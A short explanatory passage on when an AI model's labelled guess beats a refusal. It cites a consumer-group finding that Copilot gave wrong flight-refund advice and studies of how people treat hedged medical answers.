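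For everyday questions, a labelled guess is often better than an unlabelled one or a refusal. If someone asks when to prune a shrub, a probable answer is useful, and they can check it if they care about the plant. Without the label, they would have no reason to check. Abstaining makes more sense when the model's guess would be little better than chance, or when the right answer is quick to look up.

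Mistakes about medicine or legal rights can do far more harm. The British consumer organisation Which? found that Copilot wrongly told people they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. A traveller who relied on that could buy another ticket and never get her money back. On medical questions, Warren and colleagues found that people were sceptical however an answer was labelled, so a warning may add little to the caution they already have. But Kim and colleagues' participants followed many wrong medical answers, even hedged ones. When a model can't reliably guess a drug dose, it would do better to withhold the number and tell the user which leaflet or pharmacist to consult.
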